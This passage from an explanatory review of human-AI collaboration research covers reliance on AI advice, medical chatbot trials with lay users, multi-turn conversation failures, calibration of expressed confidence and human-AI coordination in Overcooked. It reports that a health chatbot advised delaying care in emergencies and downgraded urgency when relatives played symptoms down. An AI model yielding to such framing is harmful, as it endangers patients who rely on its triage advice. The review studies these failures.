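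Seeing an algorithm err evidently doesn't always lead to algorithm aversion. In this experiment, GPT-4o's estimates were on the wrong side of 50% for more than a quarter of the statements, and participants learned the right answer each time, yet they still gave the estimates most of the weight they deserved. They also saw their own mistakes, which may have made the AI's easier to forgive but did not cure their overconfidence.

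The split between overconfidence and neglect depends on strong assumptions. Agarwal and colleagues assume that everyone combines evidence in the same way and that a single number can represent what each person knows about a statement. They also did not preregister this part of the analysis.

### Why experts and laypeople may differ

Radiologists gave too little weight to the AI, while online fact-checkers gave too much to their own judgment. The fact-checking study suggests that professionals understand their own abilities but distrust outside advice, whereas amateurs overestimate their abilities but are more open to advice. In an interview for *Research Shows Human-AI Shortcomings* (Krass, 2025), Moehring, who worked on both experiments, attributed the radiologists' better sense of their own accuracy to long practice.

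Logg and colleagues found in 2019 that professionals who regularly made forecasts gave an algorithm's advice less weight than laypeople did, which made their forecasts less accurate.

However, the two experiments differed in much more than expertise. The fact-checkers had to answer questions to show they understood that the AI was calibrated, and then saw how it did on every statement. The radiologists knew that the AI could see only the X-ray. They sometimes also had the patient's symptoms and laboratory results, which gave them a legitimate reason to prefer their own judgment in some cases. Giving experts and laypeople the same task and the same AI would be a much better test.

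Experts can also overestimate their own abilities. In the trivia tournaments, Gor and colleagues found that the strongest teams were particularly likely to stick with a wrong answer when an AI agreed with it. The researchers attribute this to overconfidence.

It's also unclear how well the weights describe what people do. In an experiment in *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid, 2026), 377 people each looked at 160 photographs and estimated the chance that the person shown was over 21. They then saw an AI's prediction, either "more likely over 21" or "more likely under 21", and could revise their estimate.

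People changed their stated probability most when they were nearly certain and the AI contradicted them, less when they were undecided, and hardly at all when the AI confirmed a strong opinion. If they had used fixed weights in log-odds, advice would have changed their stated probability most when they were undecided and least when they were nearly certain.

Two other rules predicted the changes better. Under one, people move part of the way towards the nearest belief that fits the advice, and don't move if their belief already fits. For example, someone who thinks there is a 5% chance that a person is over 21 and hears "more likely over 21" would move part of the way towards 50%, while someone already at 80% would stay there.

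The AI in the photograph experiment gave a verdict without a probability, so the weights may still work well enough for the radiologists and fact-checkers. But it is safer to use them to summarize how far people moved than to explain how people think. The experiment also casts doubt on the idea that confident people ignore advice, although they had the most room to change their answers.

### Physicians with GPT-4

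The most widely discussed example of doctors failing to benefit from an AI that outperformed them is now mainly of historical interest. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh et al., 2024) randomly assigned 50 physicians to work through written cases using their usual reference sources, either with or without GPT-4. The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, a difference that could be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians who worked without it.

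The scores don't show whether the physicians rejected correct answers or never saw them. The physicians decided what to ask GPT-4 and how to ask it, whereas the researchers gave it carefully written instructions when they tested it alone. Some physicians may therefore never have received the advice that would have helped them, which would lower the team's score but isn't under-reliance.

Later trials had better results. In *GPT-4 Assistance for Improvement of Physician Performance on Patient Care Tasks* (2025), Goh and colleagues asked 92 physicians to decide on treatment and further care in a set of cases. Those with GPT-4 scored 6.5 percentage points higher than those without it, and about the same as GPT-4 alone. GPT-4 can therefore help physicians with some tasks, even though the 2024 trial found no clear benefit.

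*From Tool to Teammate* (Everett et al., 2025) removed most of the uncertainty about what physicians had asked by testing a system that made its own diagnosis of each case and then set out where it agreed and disagreed with the clinician. The 70 clinicians in the trial averaged 85% when the AI gave its opinion first and 82% when they gave theirs first, compared with 75% with traditional resources. This fits the idea that some physicians in the 2024 trial never obtained GPT-4's best advice. But the two trials used different models, cases and participants, so we can't tell from comparing them how much of the improvement came from the way the advice reached people.

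### A tournament that measured both failures

The trivia tournaments offer clearer evidence, because teams gave their own answers before they saw the AI's. Each team of up to three people worked with two AI players. On the bonus questions, the team agreed on an answer, saw each AI's answer, confidence score and explanation, and then decided what to submit. The 23 human players averaged just over three years of competitive experience, and some had appeared on national game shows.

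Gor and colleagues report that human-AI teams did better over 1,440 decisions than either the people or the AI players alone. When teams started with a wrong answer, they missed 3.9% of their opportunities to adopt a correct one from the AI. AI players misled them into dropping a correct answer 1.7% of the time. Under-reliance was therefore more than twice as common as over-reliance, though both were rare.

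The rate of under-reliance was low on average, but it rose to 64.5% when one of the AI players agreed with a team's wrong answer. The paper attributes this to confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence that supports what one already believes.

But the teams may have been reasoning well. If one AI player agrees with a team and the other has the right answer, the team sees two votes for its own answer and one against. With three roughly equal judges, siding with the majority makes sense, even though it will sometimes be wrong. The AI players' confidence scores were little help in spotting those cases, since using an AI's confidence to choose between its answer and the people's when they disagreed worked little better than chance.

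Some explanations did help. Teams abandoned wrong answers 12% more often when an AI player pointed to specific clues in the question. This suggests that part of the problem was that teams lacked good reasons to switch, which is not quite the same as distrust or overconfidence. Teams also improved with practice, and their error rate on these questions fell from 28% to 18% over the rounds.

### Learning or deference in a hospital system

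Everyday hospital data show that resistance to AI advice fell over time, but they don't show whether that is an improvement. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) followed 389 radiologists and 117,063 scans at a large academic health system that introduced an AI tool between 2019 and 2022. The tool looks for pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lung arteries, and moves suspicious scans to the top of the radiologist's queue.

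In the first year, radiologists rejected 30% of the clots the AI flagged. By the second year they rejected 12%, and the rate then levelled off. When the AI found no clot, they disagreed in 2% to 3% of cases throughout.

Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues offer two explanations. Radiologists may have learned from experience that the flags were usually right, or they may have gradually stopped questioning them. Learning should mainly have led them to reject fewer correct flags, while simple deference should have led them to accept more false ones too. Researchers can't tell which happened from the rejection rate without an independent record of which patients had a clot.

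Radiologists may also be right to reject a flag. Published results cited in the paper show that tools of this kind detect, on average, 88% of clots and correctly clear 86% of scans without one. If one scan in ten showed a clot, a tool with that accuracy would produce about nine correct flags and 13 false ones in every 100 scans, so radiologists would be right to reject more than half of the flags. The hospital's tool may well have been more accurate, but the example shows why a fall from 30% to 12% isn't necessarily an improvement.

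Over the same period, the developer also improved the tool's interface, and the average number of these scans per radiologist nearly doubled, from 5.3 to 10.4 a month. More practice with the scans could have improved radiologists' judgment, while a heavier workload could have left them less time to question the AI. Patient death rates stayed roughly the same, which is reassuring, but they are too crude a measure to detect a modest change in the number of missed clots or false alarms.

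Repeat scans don't settle who was right when a radiologist diagnosed a clot that the AI didn't flag. Among such patients who had another scan within 30 days, the radiologist and the AI agreed in 54% of cases that there was no clot. The original diagnosis may have been wrong, or the clot may have cleared in the meantime. Fewer than 4% of patients had a repeat scan, and doctors presumably ordered these scans for patients they were worried about.

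Individual radiologists also differed widely, even after five years. Some rejected half of the AI's flags, while others accepted nearly all. How often they agreed with the AI had no clear relationship with their experience, but it did vary with how they used the tool. Radiologists who moved the cursor over about a quarter of the alerts to inspect them agreed with 91% of the flags. Agreement was 81% both among those who inspected only 8% of alerts and among those who inspected 45%. The researchers suggest that those who inspected few alerts were mostly bypassing the AI, while those who inspected many were checking it closely, so radiologists with the same rejection rate may need different help.

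## What gets lost when people and AI systems talk to each other?

Some physicians in the 2024 GPT-4 trial may never have received the advice that would have helped them, because they had to work out what to ask. Most of the other experiments so far avoided this problem by giving the AI the whole case and showing its answer to the person. In an ordinary conversation, a team can lose a correct answer if the person doesn't give the model the information it needs, or if the model doesn't give its answer in a form the person can understand and recognise as right.

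### A medical-advice trial with 1,298 people

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) measured both losses in a randomised trial with adults in the UK. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, including one about a student who gets a sudden, severe headache at the cinema. For each scenario, they agreed on the right course of action, on a five-point scale from self-care to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors then listed the conditions that could explain the symptoms.

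The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of three LLMs (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or to a control group, whose members could use whatever they normally would at home. Most of the control group searched the internet or relied on what they already knew. Everyone played the part of the patient, chose a course of action and listed the conditions they had considered. Each group gave 600 responses, at most two per person. The researchers also gave the full scenarios directly to the models.

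| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone named a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model mentioned one in conversation | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| User's final answer included one | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | under 34.5% |
| Model alone chose the right action | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |
| User chose the right action | under 44.2% | under 44.2% | under 44.2% |

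The share of cases in which GPT-4o named a relevant condition was 29 percentage points lower in conversation with a user than when the model was given the full scenario. The share in which users named one in their answers was at least 31 points lower still. With Command R+, the two drops were about 18 points and at least 38. So with these two models, more was lost in passing information from the model to the person than from the person to the model. With Llama 3, the two losses were about equal.

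People with an LLM also named a relevant condition less often than the control group did. The control group's odds of naming one were 1.76 times as high (95% confidence interval 1.45 to 2.13), which implies that at most about 48% of its answers included one. The groups did not differ measurably in how well they chose a course of action. About 43% of all choices were right, compared with the 20% expected from guessing, and people in every group tended to underestimate how urgent the problem was.

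The models' average of 94.9% when working alone is a generous benchmark, because doctors wrote the scenarios and included the details a doctor would want, and real patients often don't know which details those are. But real patients can answer a follow-up question by noticing how they feel, while the participants could only reread a written description. Naming conditions may also matter less than the low scores make it seem, since someone who has decided to go to hospital doesn't need a list of possible causes, although the LLMs didn't help people make that decision either.

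### What went wrong in the conversations

Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations, one for each combination of model and scenario. In 16 of them, the user's first message left out information the model needed to identify the condition. In 7 of those, the user mentioned more symptoms later, sometimes in reply to a question from the model. Several users mostly asked narrow questions, such as whether stress could be the cause, which limited how useful the model's answers could be. One user seems to have held back information on purpose to test the model's suggestions.

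The models also mishandled information they did have. In two conversations, a model began with a correct answer and then added wrong ones after the user gave more details. In two others, it gave too much weight to an unimportant term in the user's message, such as "Saudi Arabia". Two users sent very similar descriptions of a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a dangerous bleed around the brain. One was told to lie down in a dark room, and the other was correctly told to seek emergency care.

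Correct suggestions often came mixed with wrong ones. The models mentioned an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were relevant. Users listed an average of 1.33 conditions in their final answers, of which 38.7% were relevant. Picking from the models' suggestions at random would have given about 34%, so users' own judgment improved the list only slightly. They had little information to help them decide which suggestions to keep.

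Thirty conversations are too few to show how common each problem was, but they suggest that neither the users nor the models were solely to blame. Some users managed to redirect the conversation after the model made a mistake.

### Exams and simulated patients missed the problem

Developers usually test a model's medical knowledge with exam questions. Bean and colleagues selected 236 questions from MedQA, which is based on medical licensing exams, that covered the same conditions as the scenarios. In 56 of 60 comparisons, a model scored higher on these questions than people using it did on the matching scenario. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on the exam questions while fewer than 20% of its users got the scenario right. The two sets of scores were only weakly related, so exam scores couldn't be used to predict which scenarios people would find difficult.

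The researchers then replaced the participants with LLMs instructed to act as patients. Across 300 conversations, these simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time and chose the right course of action 57.3% of the time, well above the results for real people. Their results also varied much less. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, either all ten simulated patients chose the right action or none did. Simulated patients and real people also differed in which conditions they identified most often.

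Chang, Anderson and Hofman (2025), in *ChatBench*, had a similar problem when they used GPT-4o to simulate people answering multiple-choice questions with an AI's help. The simulation greatly overestimated how well people would do, and its accuracy on each question correlated with real people's accuracy at only about 0.4. Training it on real conversations raised the correlation to about 0.64. Simulated users can become more realistic, but researchers need records of real users to train and check them.

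### ChatBench and the gap between benchmark scores and results with users

Those records are the main contribution of ChatBench, a public dataset that also supplied the conversations Riedl and Weidmann analysed. It contains 7,336 conversations with GPT-4o or Llama-3.1-8B about 396 questions from MMLU, a standard multiple-choice test for LLMs, along with the answers that people and the models gave when working alone. Some participants answered each question before consulting the AI, while others could consult it immediately.

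Models tested on MMLU usually have to reply with a single letter. Chang and colleagues found that scores from this method differed from the accuracy of people using the same models by an average of 21 percentage points. When they let the models reply at length, as a chatbot would, the average difference fell to 10 points. According to *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (2026), scores obtained through a developer's interface also may not hold for the chatbot people use.

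Differences between models also shrank once people were involved. GPT-4o on its own, replying at length, was 25 points more accurate than Llama. People using GPT-4o were 9 points more accurate than people using Llama when they went straight to the AI, and 5 points when they answered first. An organisation choosing between the two on benchmark scores alone would greatly overestimate the benefit of using GPT-4o.

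These results also weaken Riedl and Weidmann's case that people with GPT-4o achieve complementarity. When Chang and colleagues let GPT-4o reply at length, GPT-4o alone did significantly better than people working with it on all three levels of mathematics. Across all subjects, people with GPT-4o were less accurate than GPT-4o alone on 57% of questions and more accurate on 15%. Whether the team beats the AI may therefore depend on how researchers test the AI alone.

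To find out where answers were lost, Chang and colleagues looked at questions that a model answered correctly in all 50 attempts on its own but that a person using the model got wrong. The table shows what the model told the person in these cases.

| What the model told the person | GPT-4o | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| The right answer | 36% | 23% |
| A wrong answer | 21% | 43% |
| No clear answer | 43% | 34% |

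In most of these failures, the person never received the right answer, so they had no good advice to reject. In 69% of the failures with GPT-4o and 58% of those with Llama, the person's first real message did not closely copy the question. People often asked a related but vaguer question, for example by leaving out a number needed for a calculation.

In the medical trial, by contrast, most of the models mentioned a relevant condition, but users then failed to pick it. The tasks may explain the difference, because deciding which of three possible diagnoses fits takes more judgment than matching a clear answer to a multiple-choice option.

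Conversation sometimes helped as well. Chang and colleagues examined conversations in which a person correctly answered a question that the model almost never got right alone. In nearly half of them, the model gave the right answer, which suggests that the person's way of asking had helped it. In the rest, the person found the right answer without getting it from the model. GPT-4o classified all these conversations, so some labels may be wrong.

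Only 34% of conversations followed the pattern a benchmark assumes, in which the person enters something close to the original question, the model answers, and the person submits that answer.

### Have newer models solved the problem?

Bean and colleagues collected their data between August and October 2024, and developers have since replaced all three models. No published trial seems to have repeated the experiment with the leading models of 2026. The closest is *The Diagnostic and Triage Capacity of Laypeople-large Language Model Collaboration in China*, a trial by Huazhong University of Science and Technology that compared help from an LLM with ordinary internet searches. It enrolled 6,360 people and finished in July 2025, so even its models are more than a year old.

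Tests without human users suggest that some of the models' weaknesses remain. In *Evaluating the accuracy of ChatGPT model versions for giving care-seeking advice*, Kopka, He and Feufel (2026) gave 45 medical cases to 22 ChatGPT models and asked whether each case needed emergency care, other medical care or only self-care. The most accurate model, o1-mini, was right 74% of the time, and newer models were no better overall. Better communication can't fully solve the problem if a model misjudges urgency even with a complete description.

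Ramaswamy and colleagues (2026), in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, tested a health service that OpenAI launched in January 2026. In more than half of the emergencies, it recommended seeking care within 24 to 48 hours instead of going to an emergency department. In borderline cases, the odds that its recommendation would change were 11.7 times as high (3.7 to 36.6) when the message included friends or relatives playing the symptoms down, and most of the changes were towards less urgent care.

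The Nightly's *Medical advice from AI chatbots under microscope* reports a similar problem with incomplete information. In research co-authored by Marc Succi of Mass General Brigham, a US hospital group, versions of ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude, DeepSeek and Grok were wrong 80% of the time when they had only limited early information about a patient, but performed well once the information was more complete.

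### Models that give advice before asking questions

Doctors don't expect patients to know which symptoms matter, so they ask. In *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late*, Hua, Ayubcha and colleagues (2026) tested whether LLMs also ask when a patient's first message is short and sounds harmless. They wrote four cases that each become more worrying as the patient reveals more, and in July 2026 they tested three models chosen to resemble ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude on these cases.

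In 9 of the 12 conversations, the model's first reply gave advice on managing the problem at home before the patient had answered any questions. Eight of the 12 asked at least three questions relevant to how urgent the problem was, but often in the same message as the advice, so a patient could have read the advice and closed the chat without answering them.

The questions also missed important facts. One patient wrote only that they were throwing up and thought it might be food poisoning. They later said that they had diabetes, had skipped their insulin and were breathing strangely, which together suggest a life-threatening complication called diabetic ketoacidosis. None of the three models asked about long-term illnesses or medicines in its first reply. When another patient wrote only "leg sore maybe pulled it", all three gave advice for a strained muscle before asking anything that might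 have revealed a blood clot.

The models did much better when the first message was "chest hurt". All three began with warning signs and asked questions, presumably because chest pain already sounds serious. They also corrected most of the dangerous plans patients mentioned, such as going to sleep and waiting for the symptoms to pass. People who don't realise that anything serious is wrong may therefore be at the greatest risk, because their messages are the least likely to prompt questions.

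Getting models to ask questions before giving advice seems easier than getting them to ask the right ones. A short instruction to ask first stopped all the early home-care advice, but only one of the three models then asked the vomiting patient about illnesses or medicines in its first reply.

These cases demonstrate that chatbots can make such mistakes, but they don't measure how often. Hua and colleagues wrote the cases to expose this weakness and ran each one only once per model and condition, without human patients. Some early advice is harmless or helpful, such as telling someone who is vomiting to keep drinking water.

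### Requests that arrive in pieces

Even when a person eventually provides all the facts, the model may not put them together properly. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) took 600 tasks that LLMs could handle as single messages and split each into several smaller messages. In one task, Jay makes 20 snowballs an hour, 2 melt every 15 minutes, and he wants 60. In the split version, the user first asks only how long until Jay is ready for the snowball fight, then supplies the rest in later messages.

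A model that answers before it receives the fact about melting will answer three hours. The correct answer is five, because 8 snowballs melt every hour, leaving Jay a net gain of only 12. To reach it, the model has to discard its earlier answer when it receives the new fact.

Laban and colleagues simulated more than 200,000 conversations with 15 models, using another LLM as the user. On average, the models' scores were 39% lower when the information came in pieces rather than in a single message. The size of the drop varied by task, including for two models with some of the best single-message results.

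| Task | GPT-4.1, one message | GPT-4.1, in pieces | Gemini 2.5 Pro, one message | Gemini 2.5 Pro, in pieces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing code | 96.6 | 72.6 | 97.4 | 68.1 |
| Querying a database | 93.0 | 46.0 | 97.3 | 43.8 |
| Giving commands to software | 94.7 | 62.9 | 97.8 | 36.3 |
| Describing a table | 54.6 | 28.6 | 54.8 | 46.2 |
| Solving maths problems | 91.7 | 70.7 | 90.2 | 64.3 |
| Summarising documents | 26.5 | 13.3 | 31.2 | 24.9 |

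Splitting the tasks into pieces removed little information. When the researchers put all the pieces into one message as a list, the models kept 95.1% of their original performance. Splitting a task into even two messages caused problems for both models they tested this way.

The models became much less reliable when the information came in pieces, although their best work declined less. Across ten runs of each task, scores for the good runs fell by 16%, while the gap between good and bad runs more than doubled, to about 50 points. A user who gets a poor answer may therefore get a good one by starting again, but would first have to recognise that the answer was poor.

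Laban and colleagues found that models often guessed at missing details, offered a complete answer too early and then built on it even when it was wrong. They also gave too much weight to the first and last messages and too little to those in between. The two reasoning models, which work through a problem before replying, had just as much trouble. Their replies were about a third longer, and longer replies tended to contain more assumptions, which the models could later confuse with what the user had said.

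Repeating the information only partly helped. On four of the tasks, GPT-4o scored 90.9 when it received all the information as a list in one message and 59.1 when the items arrived separately. GPT-4o scored 76.6 when the simulated user ended the conversation by restating everything. That message contained the same information as the list, so the remaining loss of about 14 points must have come from the earlier conversation.

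Laban and colleagues think they probably underestimated the problem, since their simulated users always provided all the information eventually, which real users often don't. But the simulated users just supplied the next fact after a wrong answer, when a real person might have objected. The medical trial is another reason for caution, because its simulated users did not behave like real ones.

In *Found in Conversation*, Chen, Wu and Leskovec (2026) report that even the most advanced models still do worse when information arrives over several messages than when it arrives all at once. They trained smaller models to respond to a split request as they would to a complete one, and these models kept 92% to 100% of their single-message performance. This suggests that the weakness comes at least partly from training, though it doesn't show that the same method would work for the largest models.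 *LLMs Anchor on Chief Complaint and Fail to Integrate Evidence* (2026) describes a similar weakness in medical triage, where models stick too closely to the patient's first complaint.

### How sure the model is, and how sure it sounds

A correct answer is more useful if the person knows how much to trust it. The fact-checkers in the previous section saw a probability from GPT-4o and gave it nearly the weight it deserved. In ordinary conversation, people usually have to judge a model's confidence from its wording.

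Steyvers, Smyth and colleagues (2025), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, compared models' internal confidence with people's confidence in the same answers. They call the difference the calibration gap. They also compared how well each kind of confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, and they call that difference the discrimination gap.

Suppose a model gives one answer a 95% chance of being right and another a 60% chance, but explains both in the same assured tone. A reader who is 90% sure of each has a calibration gap of 5 points on the first and 30 on the second. The reader also can't tell which answer needs checking, although the model's estimates would have shown this.

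In their experiments with multiple-choice and short-answer questions, people overestimated the accuracy of answers that came with the models' normal explanations. Longer explanations made people more confident even when the answers were no more accurate. This is especially unhelpful in a long conversation if, as Laban and colleagues found, longer replies also tend to contain more unfounded assumptions.

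Both gaps shrank when the researchers reworded the explanations to match the models' internal confidence. So people respond to expressions of doubt, and part of the problem is that models often leave them out. But matching the wording only helps if the model's confidence is a good guide to whether its answers are correct, and GPT-5-mini's confidence was not a good guide on Xu and colleagues' deception questions.

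When Bean and colleagues asked participants in the medical trial to justify their decisions, one cited the AI's tone, explaining that "the AI seemed pretty confident". That would be a sensible reason to trust many human experts, whose reputations suffer if they sound sure and are often wrong.

### Judging a model from one good answer

People also have to decide which questions are worth asking an AI. They can't test it on everything, so they use the answers they have seen to guess how it will do on other questions. This works fairly well with people, since someone who can solve a difficult equation can almost certainly do simple arithmetic. An LLM's abilities don't always go together in this way.

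Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, collected about 19,000 examples, across 79 tasks, of how people guess which questions an LLM can answer based on answers they have already seen. People's guesses followed consistent patterns that a computer model could predict, but LLMs' performance often didn't match them. When mistakes had serious consequences, more capable models such as GPT-4 could do worse than less capable ones on the questions people chose to give them. People who see impressive answers from a strong model can come to trust it with questions it can't handle, while they give a visibly weaker model only the questions they are sure it can answer.

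More recent results suggest other ways such guesses could go wrong. Ma and colleagues (2026) tested ChatGPT 5.1 and DeepSeek V3.2 on cases of low back pain. DeepSeek's preliminary diagnoses were more accurate when the models had only the patient's main complaint, but ChatGPT reasoned better when they had structured information. Someone who chose between them after watching both handle detailed cases might pick the wrong one for a patient who had written a single vague sentence.

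The two users with symptoms of a brain bleed sent very similar messages and got opposite advice, so one good answer may not predict how a model will respond to the same problem in slightly different words. Bean and colleagues suggest that this inconsistency makes it hard for people to judge accurately what a model can do. They add that even occasional mistakes may lead people to ignore the model's good advice.

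In the same trial, when Llama 3 was given the full scenario, it named a relevant condition 99.2% of the time but recommended the right course of action only 48.8% of the time. A patient who later learned that its diagnosis had been right might reasonably trust its advice on whether to call an ambulance next time, but that advice would be wrong about half the time.

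## When do differences in reasoning between people and AI help a team, and when do they hurt it?

An LLM that names the right illness may still give bad advice about calling an ambulance, partly because it reasons differently from a doctor. That difference also makes its opinion useful, because a partner who reasoned exactly like the person would make the same mistakes. But unfamiliar reasoning makes an AI's errors harder to predict and its good ideas harder to use.

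### Four kinds of difference

*A Taxonomy of Human and ML Strengths in Decision-Making* (Rastogi, Leqi and colleagues, 2022) sorts the differences between people and machine-learning systems by the part of a decision they affect.

| Part of the decision | How people and AI can differ | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Goals | An AI often pursues a measurable stand-in for what people want | A hospital tool used the past cost of patients' care to predict how much care they needed, which contributed to worse decisions for Black patients than for white ones |
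| Information | Each has facts or experience the other lacks | A doctor can see the patient, while an AI may have learned from far more past cases |
| Processing | People look for causes and can learn from a few examples, while AI finds statistical patterns in large datasets | People often adapt better to unfamiliar cases, while AI picks up smaller differences between numbers |
| Output | Each has different actions available and expresses doubt differently | Someone screening reports of child abuse can phone for more information, while a risk model can only recommend whether to investigate |

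Differences in information and processing let each member correct the other, as when people pricing houses could see photos that the AI couldn't. Differences in goals are harder to evaluate. For example, a banker may overrule a credit model to keep a good relationship with a client, but a study that measured only loan repayment could count this as under-reliance.

Rastogi and colleagues also simulated two decision-makers who each saw some of ten relevant facts. Blending their answers was more often best when they had no facts in common, while using only one of the answers was more often best when they shared most of the facts. The simulation used the true outcomes to find the best weights for each case, so it shows where a gain is possible but not how a real team could achieve it.

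Parts of the taxonomy fit older systems better than LLMs. It lists consistency as a strength of machines, because a standard model always gives the same output for the same input. But Laban and colleagues found that an LLM can do well on one run of a task and badly on the next.

LLMs may also reason more like people than the taxonomy suggests. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) found that people and LLMs tended to get the same everyday reasoning questions wrong, and that small changes in wording led both to make mistakes. People were right 71% of the time, compared with 87% for GPT-5.2 and 90% for DeepSeek-R1, but these two models' answers matched the human pattern less closely. Models like these can correct more of a person's mistakes, but which questions the person finds hard becomes a poorer guide to which ones the models will get wrong.

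### Learning where an AI goes wrong

Researchers call the conditions under which an AI errs its error boundary. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams*, imagine a doctor who uses a 95% accurate AI to predict which patients will return to hospital. After a year, she has learned to trust it on elderly patients. The developer then replaces it with a 98% accurate version that makes its mistakes on elderly patients, but she still trusts its predictions for them.

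They tested this with a game in which online workers inspected objects on an assembly line with an AI called Marvin. The right labels were random, so nobody could become good at the task. The only thing workers could learn was which objects Marvin got wrong, such as those that were both blue and square. Accepting a correct label earned 4 cents, and accepting a wrong one cost 16. Workers could instead have the computer work out the right label, which neither earned nor cost them anything.

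Marvin was 80% accurate at first, so a worker who always accepted its answer would earn nothing on average. A worker who knew exactly when it erred could earn $3.20 per 100 objects. Halfway through the 150 rounds, some workers got a version that was 85% accurate. For one group, the new version erred only on some of the objects the old one had got wrong, such as small blue squares. For another group, the new version made some errors on objects the old one had labelled correctly. In both cases, the new version's errors depended on three features instead of two, so the two error patterns were equally complicated.

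When an update to the AI, Marvin, introduced no new errors, workers who received it did better than those who kept the old version. When an update introduced new errors, workers who received it did worse, even though the updated AI was more accurate.

The payments help explain why. A worker who learned the new boundary perfectly could earn at most $3.40 per 100 objects, only 20 cents more than before. A worker who kept their old habits would lose 20 cents on every new error, because they would miss the 4 cents they used to earn and pay a 16-cent penalty. If 5 of the 15 remaining errors were new, that worker's earnings would fall to $2.20.

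The harm therefore depends on the size of the penalty for mistakes, and here a mistake cost four times what a right answer earned. The harm may also fade, since performance stabilized again after the disruption. Marvin's workers had no way to judge an object for themselves, whereas a doctor might notice that a prediction about an elderly patient looks odd. But few real systems have an error boundary as simple as "blue squares".

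Ordinary retraining can easily introduce new errors. Bansal and colleagues trained models to predict reoffending, deaths in hospital and loan defaults, first on 200 examples and then on 5,000. The later versions were better overall, but they were correct on only 40% to 76% of the cases the earlier versions had got right, depending on the task and model type. Most real updates are probably less drastic than a 25-fold increase in data.

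Developers can reduce the problem by penalising new errors more heavily during training:

total loss = ordinary loss + *λ* × loss on the examples the old version got right

A larger *λ* makes the new version keep more of the old one's correct answers. In these tests, developers could avoid some of the new errors with little loss of accuracy, but avoiding nearly all of them made the update noticeably less accurate.

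Some error boundaries are also easier to learn than others. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Bansal, Nushi and colleagues varied the number of conditions needed to describe the boundary, whether the AI always erred when those conditions held, and the number of features in the task. People learned best when the boundary had few conditions and the AI erred every time they were met.

An LLM can fail because of how the request was worded, by chance, or because of gaps in its training data, and *User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants* (2025) notes that users have no obvious way to tell which.

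Vafa and colleagues, who studied how people guess what an LLM can do, describe two imaginary models, one that can do only arithmetic and another that can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but not the simpler single-variable kind. A user who sees the second model solve multivariable problems may reasonably give it all three kinds of question, and if the questions are evenly split, a third of the answers will be wrong. A user who gives the first model only arithmetic will get no wrong answers. Comparing average accuracy understates the second model's value, because its user also gets correct answers to calculus questions that the first model can't answer. But if a wrong answer does much more harm than a right one does good, as in the assembly-line game, the weaker model could be the better choice.

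### Cooking with a partner who won't get out of the way

Even an AI that rarely makes mistakes can be a bad partner if its strategy depends on its teammate being just as good. The best-known demonstration uses a simplified version of the video game Overcooked, in which two cooks try to make and deliver as many onion soups as they can.

AI systems often learn games through self-play, playing against or alongside copies of themselves. In *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019) explain why this works better for competition than for teamwork. In one of their examples, a competitive AI picks the move that guarantees it 3 points against a perfect opponent, and it gets 7 if the opponent makes a mistake. In the cooperative version, the AI picks the move that leads to 8 points if its partner also plays perfectly, but they both get 1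 if the partner makes a mistake.

The researchers paired 60 people with one of three AI cooks in five kitchens. Two of the cooks had learned by playing with other AI systems. The third had practised with a rough imitation of human players, built from about eight recorded games per kitchen. People scored higher with the third cook in three kitchens, and about the same as with the better of the other two cooks in the remaining kitchens.

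The self-play cooks had picked up rigid habits. In one kitchen, the AI used only the top pot and waited for its soup while the person filled the bottom one. In another, it circled the counter in only one direction and kept bumping into the person until they gave way. Some people learned to work around these habits, which may be why the difference was smaller with real people than in simulations.

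This seemed to support training AI on human behaviour. Carroll and colleagues also suggested that their AI cooks might be inflexible because each had learned only one kitchen, and wondered whether self-play across many would help. In *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination*, Jha, Carvalho and colleagues (2025) found that it did. They trained an AI through self-play in a vast number of randomly generated kitchens, without any human data, then tested it with 80 people in two kitchens it hadn't trained in.

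The AI cook scored higher than one that had practised in the same kitchens with a range of AI partners. Although it scored lower than the best existing method, which had also practised there, it collided with people less often, and they rated it more adaptable, less frustrating and more enjoyable to work with. Jha and colleagues think it may have scored lower partly because it went along with people's poor strategies, so the partner people prefer may not always be the one that helps them perform best.

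Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, trained an AI cook in varied kitchens with varied AI partners. They also trained it to predict what would happen next in the kitchen, which requires anticipating the partner. In tests with 73 people, the cook scored higher than all five rivals, including Jha and colleagues' method, and people again found it the most adaptable. But the comparison left out the method that had scored highest in Jha and colleagues' experiment. *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (2026) reports that practising with varied imperfect partners also helped an AI work with 40 human players.

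People may adapt to an AI partner less than Carroll and colleagues thought. In *CoGrid & the Multi-User Gymnasium* (2026), pairs of people got better at Overcooked over repeated games, while the scores of people paired with an AI stayed flat. But the human pairs had to work out a shared strategy from scratch, so they may have had more room to improve.

### Chess engines that make worse moves and better teammates

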